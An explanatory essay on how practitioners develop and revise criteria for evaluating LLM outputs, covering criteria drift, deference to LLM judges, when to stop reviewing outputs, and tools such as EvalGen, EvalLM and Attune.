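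Levari and colleagues then tried to prevent the shift. Telling people that blue dots would become rarer didn't stop it, and neither did asking them to be consistent. People who were also offered a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent participants shifted less, but they still shifted. When blue dots became more common instead, the effect reversed and people called fewer dots blue.

The last of the team's seven experiments used text, so it was closer to grading a model's output than judging a dot that appears for half a second is. In it, 84 students approved or rejected 240 short proposals for scientific studies, as if they were on an ethics board. Other people had already rated how ethical the proposals were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a natural remedy for itching.

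For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. Students who saw a constant share didn't become stricter.

*'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 138 students in Germany. The students read 240 statements and decided whether each described part of a mental illness. One statement, for example, was about a person who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw. When clear cases became rare, students were more likely to count borderline ones as part of a mental illness. The effect was small, though (*p* = 0.02), and the researchers estimate that a study of this size would detect such an effect only about 65% of the time.

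If the same thing happens with model outputs, it could hide a team's progress. Suppose a team improves its prompt so that the share of replies with serious faults drops from 30% to 5%. Its graders may then start to fail replies they would have accepted a month earlier, and the reported failure rate would fall less than it should. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work on social problems may overlook their own success for the same reason.

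The effect isn't universal. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment online, with data from 51 people. Each person did it twice, once without feedback and once with a message after every dot saying whether the answer was right. When blue became rare, people called more of the dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it.

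The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice that they rarely answer "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice how often their "blue" answers are wrong. Practitioners usually grade outputs without an answer key, so their situation is more like the version without feedback.

Albrecht and Spektor describe other limits of the effect in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*. Researchers have found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's. It also shrank or vanished in a later study by Levari, when examples of the rare category became more extreme as they became rarer. This fits the theory that people judge each item by its place among the others they have seen. A grader who still sees an occasional terrible reply might therefore stay more lenient towards mediocre ones.

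It is unclear how much of this applies to the EvalGen participants. Some of them stopped after ten grades, while the students on the imaginary ethics board read 240 proposals. EvalGen also chose which outputs to show, alternating between likely good and likely bad ones based on its assertions. Bad outputs were therefore unlikely to become rare during a session, but a good output often followed a bad one, which could have made the contrast more noticeable.

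The students in these experiments also had no written criteria to revise. Two EvalGen participants relaxed the proper-noun rule deliberately, so a shift that people don't notice can't by itself explain their change. But reading many faulty outputs may have made the stricter version seem unreasonable to them.

### When the judge persuades the grader

An LLM judge can also change a grader's mind. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the IBM experiment. Some participants changed their expected verdicts to match the judge's, especially after reading its explanation, which often convinced them that the judge was right.

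One participant was grateful for this, saying that the judge had been "more accurate than me on my own faithfulness metric" and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. Another resisted, complaining that the judge was "opinionated" about how to evaluate the emails.

The first case seems to be correction. A reader may miss that a chatbot said the company will pay for business class when the policy doesn't cover it. If the judge points out the error, the reader can check the policy and revise the verdict. The criterion and its meaning stay the same, and the new verdict would be right even if the judge had never commented.

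Disagreements about inclusivity are harder to classify. Suppose someone passes an email that mentions Christmas, and the judge fails it because some employees don't celebrate Christmas. The person might realise that this matters to them, or might assume that the judge knows better. One way to tell is to ask them to apply the judge's reason to other emails. If they now object to every mention of a particular holiday, even in emails the judge passes, they have adopted a new criterion, but if they change only the original verdict, they are probably deferring to the judge.

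An experiment could measure deference directly. Researchers could ask a judge to write persuasive explanations for both the right and the wrong verdict on each HR answer, then show each participant one of the two at random. Participants who check the explanation against the policy should change their minds mostly when it supports the right verdict, while those who defer should follow both kinds about equally often.

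The judges in this study warranted caution. The tool detected positional bias in 35% of the evaluations, and even a judge without that bias can be consistently wrong.

Deferring to an LLM judge also makes it look better than it is. Teams often measure a judge by how frequently it agrees with people, so when someone changes a verdict to match the judge's, agreement rises even though the judge hasn't improved.

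The effect could build up in a tool that shows the judge's verdict after every grade. Lyu and colleagues found that people given feedback all drew the line between blue and purple in a similar place, because the feedback taught them the researchers' definition. People without feedback each used their own definition of "blue". Graders who see an LLM judge's verdicts might learn its standard in the same way, and their growing agreement with it would then be weak evidence that the standard is good.

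### "I know it when I see it"

Shankar and colleagues doubt that grading only uncovers a standard people already have, and ask whether it is a mistake to assume that a "ground truth" set of labels exists and that researchers "merely need to elicit" it. Their comparison with the courts comes from a remark by Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court.

In 1964, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Ohio could punish a cinema manager for showing a French film, *The Lovers*. Justice Potter Stewart thought that only hard-core pornography should be illegal. He wrote that he might never succeed in defining it, "but I know it when I see it", and that the film was not hard-core pornography.

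Taken literally, Stewart's remark is about discovery. He says he *knows*, which implies that he has a standard and can apply it, even though he can't put it into words. Shankar and colleagues use the comparison to suggest something closer to construction, in which each new case helps make the standard. They draw on Gewirtz, the legal scholar who defended judgments like Stewart's even though they can seem "utterly subjective and personal".

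The comparison is helpful for qualities like tone, where a company has to decide what it wants. Participant P8 gave two outputs bad grades only to be consistent with earlier grades, a little like a judge following precedent.

The comparison with courts works less well for facts. When the Supreme Court decides what counts as obscene, its decision becomes the law. But if refunds take ten days, a grader who passes a reply promising one in five doesn't make the promise true. Courts also give written reasons that lawyers can challenge in later cases, while a thumbs-up in a grading tool comes with none.

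Some changes are plainly mistakes, even if there is doubt about ground truth. Suppose a grader fails the reply with the five-day promise in the morning, then passes it in the afternoon because the replies in between were even worse. We can tell that the afternoon grade is wrong without a theory of what makes a reply good.

Levari and colleagues distinguish between cases where a standard should shift with the available examples and cases where it should stay fixed. A shopper who can't find yellow bananas should relax their idea of "ripe" to include speckled ones, because they want the best fruit available, but a radiologist who hasn't found a tumour all day shouldn't start to see tumours in healthy tissue. Similarly, someone choosing the best of four summaries can reasonably let the standard depend on the other three, while someone deciding whether a medical answer is safe to send shouldn't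 let it depend on the other answers they've seen.

Many criteria fall between the banana and tumour examples. One EvalGen participant, P3, wanted to set a length limit by looking at a histogram of word counts and checking whether the unusually long outputs also had other faults, such as rambling. This method is sensible, but it would fail if nearly every output rambled, because then none would look unusual.

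People have no policy document to consult on matters of taste, but they can still be wrong by their own standards. Suppose the support manager learns that she failed a reply only because it followed ten excellent ones. If she then wants to take the grade back, it was a mistake, even if no correct grade existed beforehand. Knowing about the influence may not keep her from repeating the mistake, since the judgments of the people who judged dots kept shifting even after a warning.

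Most of the changes the EvalGen participants made themselves are harder to call mistakes. P5 and P9 wanted different things done with "#Nike", and the prompt didn't settle who was right. Shankar and colleagues' doubt is reasonable in cases like this, but it shouldn't extend to whether a reply gives the correct refund policy.

### Reversing the order

An experiment could help separate the three explanations. Suppose researchers take 40 replies from the refund chatbot. Replies 1 to 10 are mostly good, with a few borderline cases, and replies 11 to 40 are mostly bad. One group of people, the forward group, grades them in order, while the backward group grades them in reverse. Everyone then regrades replies 1 to 10 without seeing their earlier grades.

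The numbers in the table are invented. Each is the average number of those ten replies that a group would grade as good.

| Explanation | Forward group, first grades | Forward group, regrades | Backward group, first grades | Backward group, regrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Construction | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Distortion by recent outputs | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

If discovery is right, the forward group overlooks a fault at first. Perhaps two of the first ten replies promise a refund date that the policy doesn't guarantee, and nobody notices until much worse promises turn up. When the forward group goes back, it fails those two replies. The backward group saw the worse promises first, so it fails the same two replies from the start, and both groups end with six.

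If people construct their criteria from the replies they read, the two groups start with different standards. The forward group reads good replies first and comes to expect both the correct policy and an acknowledgement of the complaint. The backward group, after reading 30 mostly bad replies, decides that the correct policy is enough. Each group applies its own standard consistently, and they still disagree at the end.

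Distortion reverses which group grades the good replies more generously, because a good reply looks ordinary beside other good replies and better after a run of bad ones. The forward group becomes more generous when it regrades the good replies, because it has just finished the bad ones. The backward group is generous the first time, then becomes stricter when it regrades the ten good replies it has just read.

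The criteria people write down would be a useful check on the grades. By the end, the two groups should write similar criteria if the change is discovery, and different ones if it is construction. Distortion could change the grades without changing anyone's criteria.

The test has weaknesses:

- People are inconsistent anyway. A third group should grade replies 1 to 10 twice without reading the others, to show how much grades change for no particular reason.
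- Both groups read the same 40 replies, so they could construct the same standard and look as if they had discovered it. Another group could read 30 different replies with the same kinds of fault. If it also ended with six, discovery would be more likely.
- A distortion may take time to wear off. In a second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, which used shapes instead of dots, people who had just had feedback went on judging in much the same way after it stopped. Everyone should therefore regrade the ten replies again a week later, after reading the same mixture of good and bad ones. A difference that disappears was probably distortion.
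- People who construct a new standard every time they grade, as Slovic's work suggests they might, would be hard to tell apart from people whose standard recent outputs have distorted.

Real results would also be a mixture. If the forward group ended with six good replies and the backward group with seven, most people might have discovered the same fault while a few kept a more lenient standard. The researchers would have to check individual replies and written criteria to find out.

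The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If people in the same group typically differ from their group's average by two replies, 16 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of two replies between the groups' averages 80% of the time (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2²/2² ≈ 16). The two main groups would need 32 people in total, compared with nine in the EvalGen study.

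## When do people stop revising, and how could they tell that they should?

Practitioners have to decide for themselves when to stop reading outputs and revising criteria, whereas an experimenter can ask people to grade exactly 40 replies. The IBM and EvalGen studies suggest that many practitioners stop after reading very few outputs and making very few revisions.

### Stopping when satisfied

Ashktorab and colleagues told the 15 EvalAssist participants to stop when they felt satisfied with their criteria. Each participant had six task sessions, three with each of two judging methods. The participants ran the LLM judge 131 times in total, or about 1.5 times per session. They ran it 0.72 fewer times per session with pairwise comparison than with the other method, a statistically significant difference (*F*(1, 14) = 12.64, *p* = 0.003).

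These figures imply averages of about 1.8 runs per session for direct assessment and 1.1 for pairwise comparison (131/90 ± 0.72/2). If everyone ran the judge at least once, roughly nine in ten pairwise sessions ended after the first run.

This could mean that pairwise comparison is easier, or that people checked their criteria less carefully. A pairwise criterion has fewer parts to fix, since it needs no list of options. But participants didn't find pairwise comparison significantly more or less demanding (*p* = 0.10), although a study of 15 people could easily miss a real difference. They tended to overlook the judge's explanations in pairwise comparison, so they had fewer reminders that a criterion might need work. One participant glanced at the results of a pairwise run, saw no warning of positional bias and didn't look further.

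In their conclusion, Ashktorab and colleagues say that people and the judge agreed more under direct assessment, which would suggest that the extra runs helped. But in their results, they mention only a marginal difference in agreement between tasks (*p* = 0.08) and none between the two methods. A better test would apply the finished criteria to new outputs. If the pairwise criteria worked just as well on those outputs, the people who wrote them were right to stop sooner. Ashktorab and colleagues leave that test to future work.

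Rerunning the judge also doesn't give people new outputs to read, so someone who revises a criterion ten times against the same four summaries has still read only four.

### Stopping when tired

The EvalGen participants graded outputs while they waited for GPT-4 to write assertions. Some stopped after ten grades, while others continued for up to ten minutes. Shankar and colleagues had first asked for a set number of grades and shown a progress bar. They dropped this because nobody could predict how long the wait would be, and people who reached the target might stop grading before the wait was over. In the final version, people clicked a button labelled "I'm Tired" to stop grading.

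Only three of the nine participants reopened the tool, and the others stopped because they were satisfied or tired. More than half said they would have continued with more time, but this is weak evidence because the session was about to end and they would not have to follow through.

Participants wanted to read more for different reasons. P2 regretted choosing criteria before grading anything and told the researchers they should "enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first". P1 and P7 wanted to grade more because the assertions didn't yet match their grades as well as they had hoped.

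### What each reason for stopping can miss

| Reason for stopping | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Faults in outputs that the person hasn't read |
| Fatigue or a deadline | Almost anything, because the timing has nothing to do with the outputs |
| Agreement with an LLM judge | Faults that neither the person nor the judge is looking for |
| Saturation (new outputs stop revealing new kinds of failure) | Rare faults, and faults that appear after the system changes |

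People can have good reason to be satisfied with a criterion and still be misled by that satisfaction, as with the criterion about Vivien Leigh's dress. Fatigue is a worse reason to stop revising, but people who stop because they are tired at least know that they haven't finished.

Agreement is less objective than its numerical form makes it look, because people can raise it by changing their own verdicts, as some EvalAssist participants did. A judge can also reach high agreement without catching any bad outputs. If 95 of 100 replies are good, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with a careful human 95% of the time. *AI Evals* therefore recommends tracking both the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and the share of good outputs that it passes. This judge would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

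Small samples make agreement harder to interpret. If a person and a judge agree on nine of ten outputs, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Someone who keeps grading until the agreement rate looks good may stop during a lucky streak. Luck also affected the results when Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two other systems, whose outputs they had already graded in full. They gave the tool 16 of those grades at a time, and when they picked the 16 at random, the quality of the resulting assertions varied widely over ten trials.

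Even perfect agreement shows only that the judge applies the criteria as their author would. If the support manager never thought to require a refund date, she and the judge can agree on every reply while customers keep asking when their money will arrive.

### How many outputs does it take to see a failure?

Suppose the refund chatbot promises the wrong date in 5% of its replies. The chance that none of 20 random replies has this fault is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In general, the chance that none of *n* random outputs has a failure with frequency *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

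| Outputs read | Chance of missing a 10% failure | Chance of missing a 5% failure | Chance of missing a 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% | 37% |

Someone who stops after ten random outputs will probably miss a failure that affects one reply in 20. P2's suggested minimum of 20 outputs is much better for catching common failures but helps little with rare ones.

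The table covers one failure at a time, but most products have several. If a chatbot has ten unrelated failures, each in 5% of its replies, the chance that a particular one doesn't appear in a sample of 60 replies is 5%, but the chance that at least one of the ten doesn't appear is 38%.

How long to keep revising depends on how much harm a failure does. At 10,000 replies a month, a 1% failure rate affects 100 customers. A team might accept that rate for clumsy greetings, but not for false promises about money.

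The same formula can show how common a failure might be if nobody has seen it. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. For small *p*, this limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 60 random outputs without a particular failure, its frequency is probably below 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 outputs without the failure.

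A team can use the rule to decide whether its list of failures is complete enough. It would freeze the list, draw 60 new replies at random and read them. If none shows a failure missing from the list, the team can be 95% confident that all the unlisted failures together affect fewer than about 5% of replies. The team needs to choose the number 60 in advance, because if it keeps reading until it gets 60 replies in a row without an unlisted failure, it has many chances to get such a run by luck.

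### Estimating what is still unseen

The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next output will show a new kind of failure. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of outputs read.

Suppose the support manager reads 50 random replies. She finds no fault in 38, and the other 12 have one fault each:

- Five leave out the refund date.
- Three ignore the complaint.
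- Two misstate the refund policy.
- One invents a form.
- One is in the wrong language.

Of the 50 replies she has read, two showed her a kind of failure that none of the others did. She can reasonably expect about the same share of the next few replies to show her something new, which is 2/50, or 4%.

Now suppose she reads 50 more replies and finds another invented form, another reply in the wrong language, and no new kinds of failure. Every kind of failure she has seen has now appeared at least twice, so the estimate falls to zero. Her list may still be incomplete. By the rule of three, after 50 replies without a new kind of failure, unlisted failures could still occur in up to 6% of replies.

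The estimate also depends on how finely she divides the failures. If one of the first two policy errors was about late returns and the other about gift cards, she could count them as separate kinds. She would then have four kinds seen once in the first 50 replies, and the estimate would double to 8% for the same replies. She should choose how finely to divide failures before using the estimate to decide when to stop.

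### When the arithmetic stops working

These calculations assume that the outputs are a random sample. EvalGen alternated between likely good and likely bad outputs, which was a sensible way to get a mixture of grades, but the table doesn't apply to ten outputs chosen that way. It also doesn't apply to a batch of customer complaints. *AI Evals* recommends searching for rare failures with signals such as repeated attempts or unusually long sessions, while keeping some random examples in every batch. Only the random examples can be used to estimate how common a failure is.

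The system and the questions customers ask it also have to stay the same. Sixty clean replies from last month's prompt are weak evidence about a new prompt, and an unchanged chatbot can start to fail in new ways when the company opens in another country and customers ask about customs fees.

Finally, the reader has to recognise a failure when it appears, and with criteria drift she may not recognise it until later. Suppose the support manager reads 60 replies, but only realises at the 41st that a missing refund date is a fault. Unless she rereads the first 40, she has checked only 20 replies for it. If she hasn't realised by the 60th, reading 60 replies hasn't protected her from missing this fault.

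Drift can also make a list of failures grow even when the chatbot hasn't developed any new faults. If graders become stricter as serious faults become rare, as people did in experiments by Levari and colleagues, they may keep counting smaller blemishes as new kinds of failure and never reach saturation.

### What interview studies found about saturation

The idea of saturation comes from qualitative research. In 1967 the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss told researchers to keep collecting data on a category until they found nothing that developed it further. Decades later, journals often required saturation but rarely explained how to recognise it. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tried to measure when saturation happened.

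They used 60 interviews from a health study, 30 with women in Ghana and 30 with women in Nigeria. Two analysts labelled themes in the transcripts with codes, each with a written definition and instructions for when to use it. After every six interviews, the researchers recorded new codes and changes to existing definitions. The table shows the totals for the Ghanaian interviews, which they analysed first.

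| Interviews analysed | Codes found, out of 109 for Ghana | Definition changes made, out of 36 in the whole study |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80 (73%) | 4 (11%) |
| 12 | 100 (92%) | 21 (58%) |
| 18 | 105 (96%) | 28 (78%) |
| 24 | 107 (98%) | 31 (86%) |
| 30 | 109 (100%) | 33 (92%) |

Guest and colleagues conclude that saturation had mostly occurred by the twelfth interview. The list of codes was mostly complete by then, but 42% of the changes to definitions came later. The same could happen with evaluation criteria, since the EvalGen participants both added criteria and reinterpreted old ones. Someone who stops when no new kinds of failure appear may have a nearly complete list of criteria that still need rewording.

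Of the 36 changes, 28 only clarified when to use a code. Such small clarifications can still matter a great deal to a grader, as the disagreement between P5 and P9 over "#Nike" showed.

The study also found that common themes appeared early. The first six interviews contained 34 of the 36 most widespread codes, but only 62% of the least widespread ones. This is more reassuring for a researcher describing what people have in common than for a team worried about a rare reply that could hurt someone.

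The number 12 doesn't transfer to model outputs. Each interview in this study covered 16 main questions, so it could reveal far more than a single chatbot reply. The women also had a lot in common, and they all answered the same questions in the same order. Without that consistency, Guest and colleagues say, saturation would be "a moving target". Chatbot users can ask whatever they like. The percentages are also shares of the themes the researchers eventually found, so they leave out any themes that all the interviews missed.

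Later interview studies reached different numbers. *Riddle me this*, a summary from the non-profit research organisation FHI 360, describes one in which researchers needed a median of 8 interviews to find 80% of the themes and 16 (range 11 to 26) to find 90%. Another study needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes that several cultures shared.

### How much do current guides tell people to read?

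Shankar, who led the EvalGen study, and the engineer Hamel Husain now teach evaluation together. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise practitioners to keep reviewing traces, which are complete records of user sessions, until new ones stop "revealing failure modes or changing existing ones". They recommend starting with 100 varied traces and reviewing at least that many. Practitioners should annotate at least 30 themselves before letting an AI agent suggest failures, because the agent's early guesses could bias them.

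The last part of that rule is the most valuable, because it covers changes to definitions as well as new failures. The guide cites no test of the numbers 30 and 100, but we can roughly estimate what they would catch. Thirty random traces would miss a failure that occurs in 5% of traces about a fifth of the time, while 100 would almost always catch it. If the failure occurs in only 1% of traces, 100 would miss it more than a third of the time. These estimates are rough because the guide recommends choosing varied traces with an agent's help, not random ones. A varied sample may reveal unusual failures sooner, but it can't show how common they are.

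Other recommendations use different numbers, partly because they have different purposes:

- For a quick check after a significant change, hamel.dev's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs. That allows between 36 and 90 seconds for each, which is enough for a short reply but not for a long research report.
- To build a first set of tests, Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are "a great start". Its reason is that early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. This is a good argument for measuring improvement, but it doesn't show that 50 tasks cover most of the ways a product can fail.
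- To develop and test an LLM judge, Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure. They reserve 40–45% of these for one final test, ideally with 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures. These examples measure how well the judge applies a criterion, so having plenty of them doesn't mean the list of criteria is complete.

*AI Evals* describes its advice as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases" and warns readers not to treat it as universal truth. It is reasonable to read all of these numbers the same way. They are useful minimums from very experienced people, but a team should give more weight to what it finds in its own latest outputs.

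The EvalGen paper expressed doubt that criteria would settle even if people graded for longer. Shankar has since been more optimistic about saturation. In a May 2025 chat message preserved in *Discord Channel Fetcher with Thread Support*, she wrote that the process "will eventually converge, always", and that she expected it to take a couple of rounds in simple domains and perhaps ten in complex ones.

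The two positions can be reconciled. The message is about people who keep improving their prompts, so they see fewer new failures partly because they are fixing the old ones. The paper is about people's standards, which can change even when the list of failures doesn't. A team could reach saturation with one version of its product and then find new failures in the next. *AI Evals* recommends a fresh review of at least 100 traces after a new feature, a prompt update or a change of model, and a review of 10 to 20 traces a week in between. If a week's sample of 20 random traces shows no new failures, the rule of three rules out only new failures that affect more than about 15% of sessions. A team would therefore need to combine several such weeks before concluding that its criteria still cover what the product does.

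## Which procedures and tools help people write and revise criteria?

Reading more outputs helps only if people turn what they notice into criteria. Practitioners can do this in a spreadsheet, or with a tool that uses a language model to draft criteria, criticise them or convert them into checks. The approaches differ most in where the criteria come from.

| Source of the criteria | How it works | What it tends to miss |
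|---|---|---|
| The person | Someone writes down what they care about | Anything they can't yet put into words |
| The prompt | A language model turns the prompt's instructions into criteria | Anything the prompt leaves out |
| Grades | Verdicts of "good" and "bad" decide which checks to keep | The reasons for the verdicts |
| The data | A person or a model reads outputs and names the faults or differences | Faults that don't appear in the sample |

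Most tools combine several of these. The best test of a tool would be whether its users write criteria that work better on new outputs. None of the user studies described below tested this, although some came closer than others.

### Error analysis

Husain and Shankar teach a manual procedure called error analysis. A practitioner reads outputs one at a time and writes a short, free-form note about what is wrong with each. The practitioner then sorts the notes into types of failure and turns the types that matter into pass-or-fail criteria. Qualitative researchers call the note-taking "open coding" and the sorting "axial coding".

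In this invented example, the support manager has made notes on six replies from the refund chatbot.

| Her notes | Type of failure | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Asks for the order number. It's in her first line." "Wants a photo. He attached one." | Asks for something the customer has already given | The reply doesn't ask for information that is already in the conversation |
| "Tells him to email support. This is support." "Links to the help page. She said she'd read it." | Sends the customer elsewhere | The reply deals with the request or hands it to a colleague |
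| "Promises a call from a manager. We don't do that." "Offers free return postage. We never do." | Offers something the company doesn't provide | The reply offers only what the refund policy allows |

She didn't need to think of any of these criteria beforehand, and each one comes with two replies that show a colleague what it means. She could also count the notes in each group to find the most common failure.

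She could have sorted the notes differently. The note about the help page also fits with the first pair, because in all three replies the chatbot ignored something the customer had said or sent. Those three replies would fail a criterion about taking the customer's message into account, but the reply that told a customer to email support would pass. Error analysis helps people find failures, but they still have to decide which failures are of the same kind.

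The studies of criteria drift support reading outputs first, since the dietitians and several EvalGen participants found new criteria that way. However, neither study compared error analysis with another procedure, such as rereading the refund policy, so they don't show that it leads to better criteria.

Writing the notes can also be difficult. In *MetricMate*, Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues (2025) gave four software engineers and two PhD students in computing 20 minutes to list criteria for 50 outputs from a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. The participants found it easier to spot a bad output than to explain what was wrong with it. One objected to a reply that used the phrase "it sucks", but could only say that replies "should not be like that".

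In error analysis, "it sucks" would be a good enough note, since people can write the rule after they have seen more examples. But the procedure doesn't resolve disagreements. One of the six wanted the chatbot to skip small talk, such as saying sorry that the patient felt unwell, while two others thought such remarks showed empathy.

The study's tool, also called MetricMate, lets people drag outputs into groups before naming what the outputs have in common. A language model then suggests criteria that might explain the groups, and the user can look at examples that pass and fail. This order is sensible because the model's first suggestions can't influence how people sort the outputs.

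### Stating criteria first

*EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for comparing two prompts against the user's own criteria. Users start by naming and describing each criterion, or by adapting one from a dictionary of criteria from earlier research. (EvalAssist, by Ashktorab and colleagues, has a similar catalogue.) GPT-4 then compares the prompts' outputs on each criterion, explains its verdict and highlights the passages it relied on.

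GPT-4 also reviews the criteria and can suggest rewording a vague criterion, merging two that overlap, or splitting one that is too broad. One participant's criterion, "Engagingness", required a response to be engaging enough for a young child to understand the concept. The tool suggested splitting it into "Simplicity", for simple language, and "Creativity", for creative elements such as analogies or stories. The participant accepted and found that the split clarified how the two qualities differed.

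Splitting the criterion also changed what it required. The original didn't mention analogies or stories, and an explanation could engage a child in other ways, such as by suggesting an experiment to try at home. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to add new information when it revised a criterion, but it added some here.

Twelve people with one month to two years of prompt-writing experience tried the tool. Each spent 35 minutes with the full version and 35 minutes with a manual version that kept the dictionary but had no LLM judge or suggestions. They worked on prompts for explaining science to children and for finding new angles on a news story.

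| Average per participant | Full version | Manual version | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at the end | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.55 |
| Changes to criteria | 22.7 | 13.3 | 0.04 |
| Own rating of how clear their criteria were (1–7) | 6.4 | 4.9 | <0.01 |
| Own rating of how complete their criteria were (1–7) | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.06 |
| Outputs evaluated | 20.4 | 10.1 | 0.03 |
| Prompts tried | 5.0 | 8.4 | 0.01 |

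Participants thought their criteria were clearer with the full version, but nobody else checked. The researchers could have asked colleagues to grade the same outputs with both sets of criteria. More agreement with the full version's criteria would show that they were clearer. The number of outputs evaluated is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 evaluated them and participants verified only some of its verdicts. Participants may not have read any more outputs than they did with the manual version.

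Kim and colleagues also tested the criteria without users, on 19 writing and role-play requests from a public benchmark where people had already voted on which of two responses was better. An LLM judge with general criteria agreed with the votes 63.9% of the time. After the review tool refined and split those criteria, agreement rose to 71.3%. The tool's suggestions seemed to improve the criteria, at least for an LLM judge. But the judge reached 69.9% when it simply chose the better response without separate criteria, and with only 19 requests, the 1.4-point difference could easily be chance.

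### Turning grades into checks

A prompt is a convenient source of criteria because it already lists much of what its author wants. In *CoPrompter* (2024), a language model breaks the prompt's instructions into questions about the output, and users edit, delete or add to them. EvalGen also gets its suggestions from the prompt, but then uses a person's grades to decide how to check each criterion. It works in four steps:

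1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria. The user edits the list and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for each criterion. EvalGen runs them all on the outputs and discards any that crash.
3. While they run, the user gives outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the user's grades, as long as it doesn't fail too many good outputs. In the user study, the limit was 20%.

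EvalGen estimates how likely each output is to be bad so that it can alternate between likely good and likely bad ones. It scores each output by adding up the pass rates of the assertions that the output fails. Failing an assertion that 90% of outputs pass adds 0.9 to the score, while failing one that only 10% pass adds 0.1, because a rare failure is more informative.

The measure of how well assertions match the grades is called alignment. It is the harmonic mean of coverage (*C*) and one minus the false failure rate (*F*):

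alignment = 2*C*(1 − *F*) / (*C* + 1 − *F*)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. An assertion that fails every output catches all the bad ones (*C* = 1) but also fails all the good ones (*F* = 1), so its alignment is zero.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that writes both criteria and assertions without asking anyone which criteria matter. One task was to write product descriptions for an online shop. Of 100 descriptions, the researchers had graded 49 as bad and 51 as good. The results work out as follows:

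- **EvalGen:** 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 66%
- **SPADE:** 2 × 0.49 × 0.61 / (0.49 + 0.61) = 54%

The difference is easier to picture as numbers of descriptions.

| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 4 | 9 |
| Bad descriptions caught, out of 49 | 36 | 24 |
| Good descriptions wrongly failed, out of 51 | 20 | 20 |

EvalGen caught 12 more bad descriptions than SPADE with fewer than half as many assertions. To keep complaints from reviews out of the descriptions, SPADE wrote code that searched for phrases like "never order" and "disappointed", while EvalGen used an LLM judge to check that the whole description was positive. But even EvalGen's assertions would be annoying to use, since 20 of the 56 descriptions they rejected were good.

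EvalGen and SPADE tied on the other task, extracting information from 84 conversations between doctors and patients. Each caught nine of the 27 bad outputs and wrongly failed about six of the 57 good ones. EvalGen used three assertions and SPADE used five.

SPADE had the advantage of receiving all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per task. But the researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves, and two of them had graded every output, which favored EvalGen. Nearly all the criteria they chose, such as a word limit, no links and no personal information, were also instructions in the prompts. The result therefore suggests that having a person pick which instructions to check is helpful. It doesn't show whether grading helps people find criteria that the prompt leaves out.

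EvalGen can also keep the wrong check, because each grade applies to a whole output. Suppose a user grades ten outputs and marks five as bad, only one of them because of a hashtag. A correct hashtag check fails only that output, so its coverage is 20% and its alignment is 33%. A faulty check that happens to fail three of the bad outputs and none of the good ones has an alignment of 75%, so EvalGen would keep it instead. Several participants asked to grade each criterion separately, which would fix this but take longer.

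### Criteria from comparisons

Chopra and colleagues designed Attune after watching 12 people adjust an LLM's scores through a chat window. Small requests often had large or unpredictable effects. One participant wanted to change a few scores, "but the LLM re-scored everything". Another got a different spread of scores from the same prompt. A third wanted a fixed rule capping essays under 5,000 characters at a score of 5, which the chat tool could not enforce.

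Attune derives criteria from the data by having a language model compare pairs of records, such as two essays. For each pair, the model picks the better one or calls a tie, and lists its reasons. It then merges the reasons into a set of criteria and checks every record against each criterion. The paper puts the number of comparisons at 25% of all possible pairs, but its formula gives about half. For 500 essays, that means between 31,000 and 63,000 comparisons.

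The model's comparisons can contradict each other, so Attune chooses the scores with the lowest total penalty. Giving different scores to two texts judged equal adds a penalty of two, and contradicting any other verdict adds one. Suppose the model judges essay A better than B, B better than C, and A and C equally good. No scores can satisfy all three verdicts. The lowest total penalty is one, which results from giving A and C the same score and B either a higher or a lower one.

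When a user corrects a score, Attune treats the correction as a constraint it must satisfy. If a teacher drags essay C to the lowest score, A drops there too, and B ends up above both. That one correction settles the order of all three essays, but putting A below B contradicts one of the model's verdicts. With hundreds of essays, a single correction would compete with many more comparisons. Attune shows which scores have changed.

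Users can also ask for a particular spread of scores, which Attune tries to approximate, or edit its scoring rules. Attune builds these rules from criteria that are much more common at one score than at the others. A rule for badly injured patients might combine altered consciousness with slow blood flow to the skin. If the user changes a rule's score, every record that matches the rule gets the new score.

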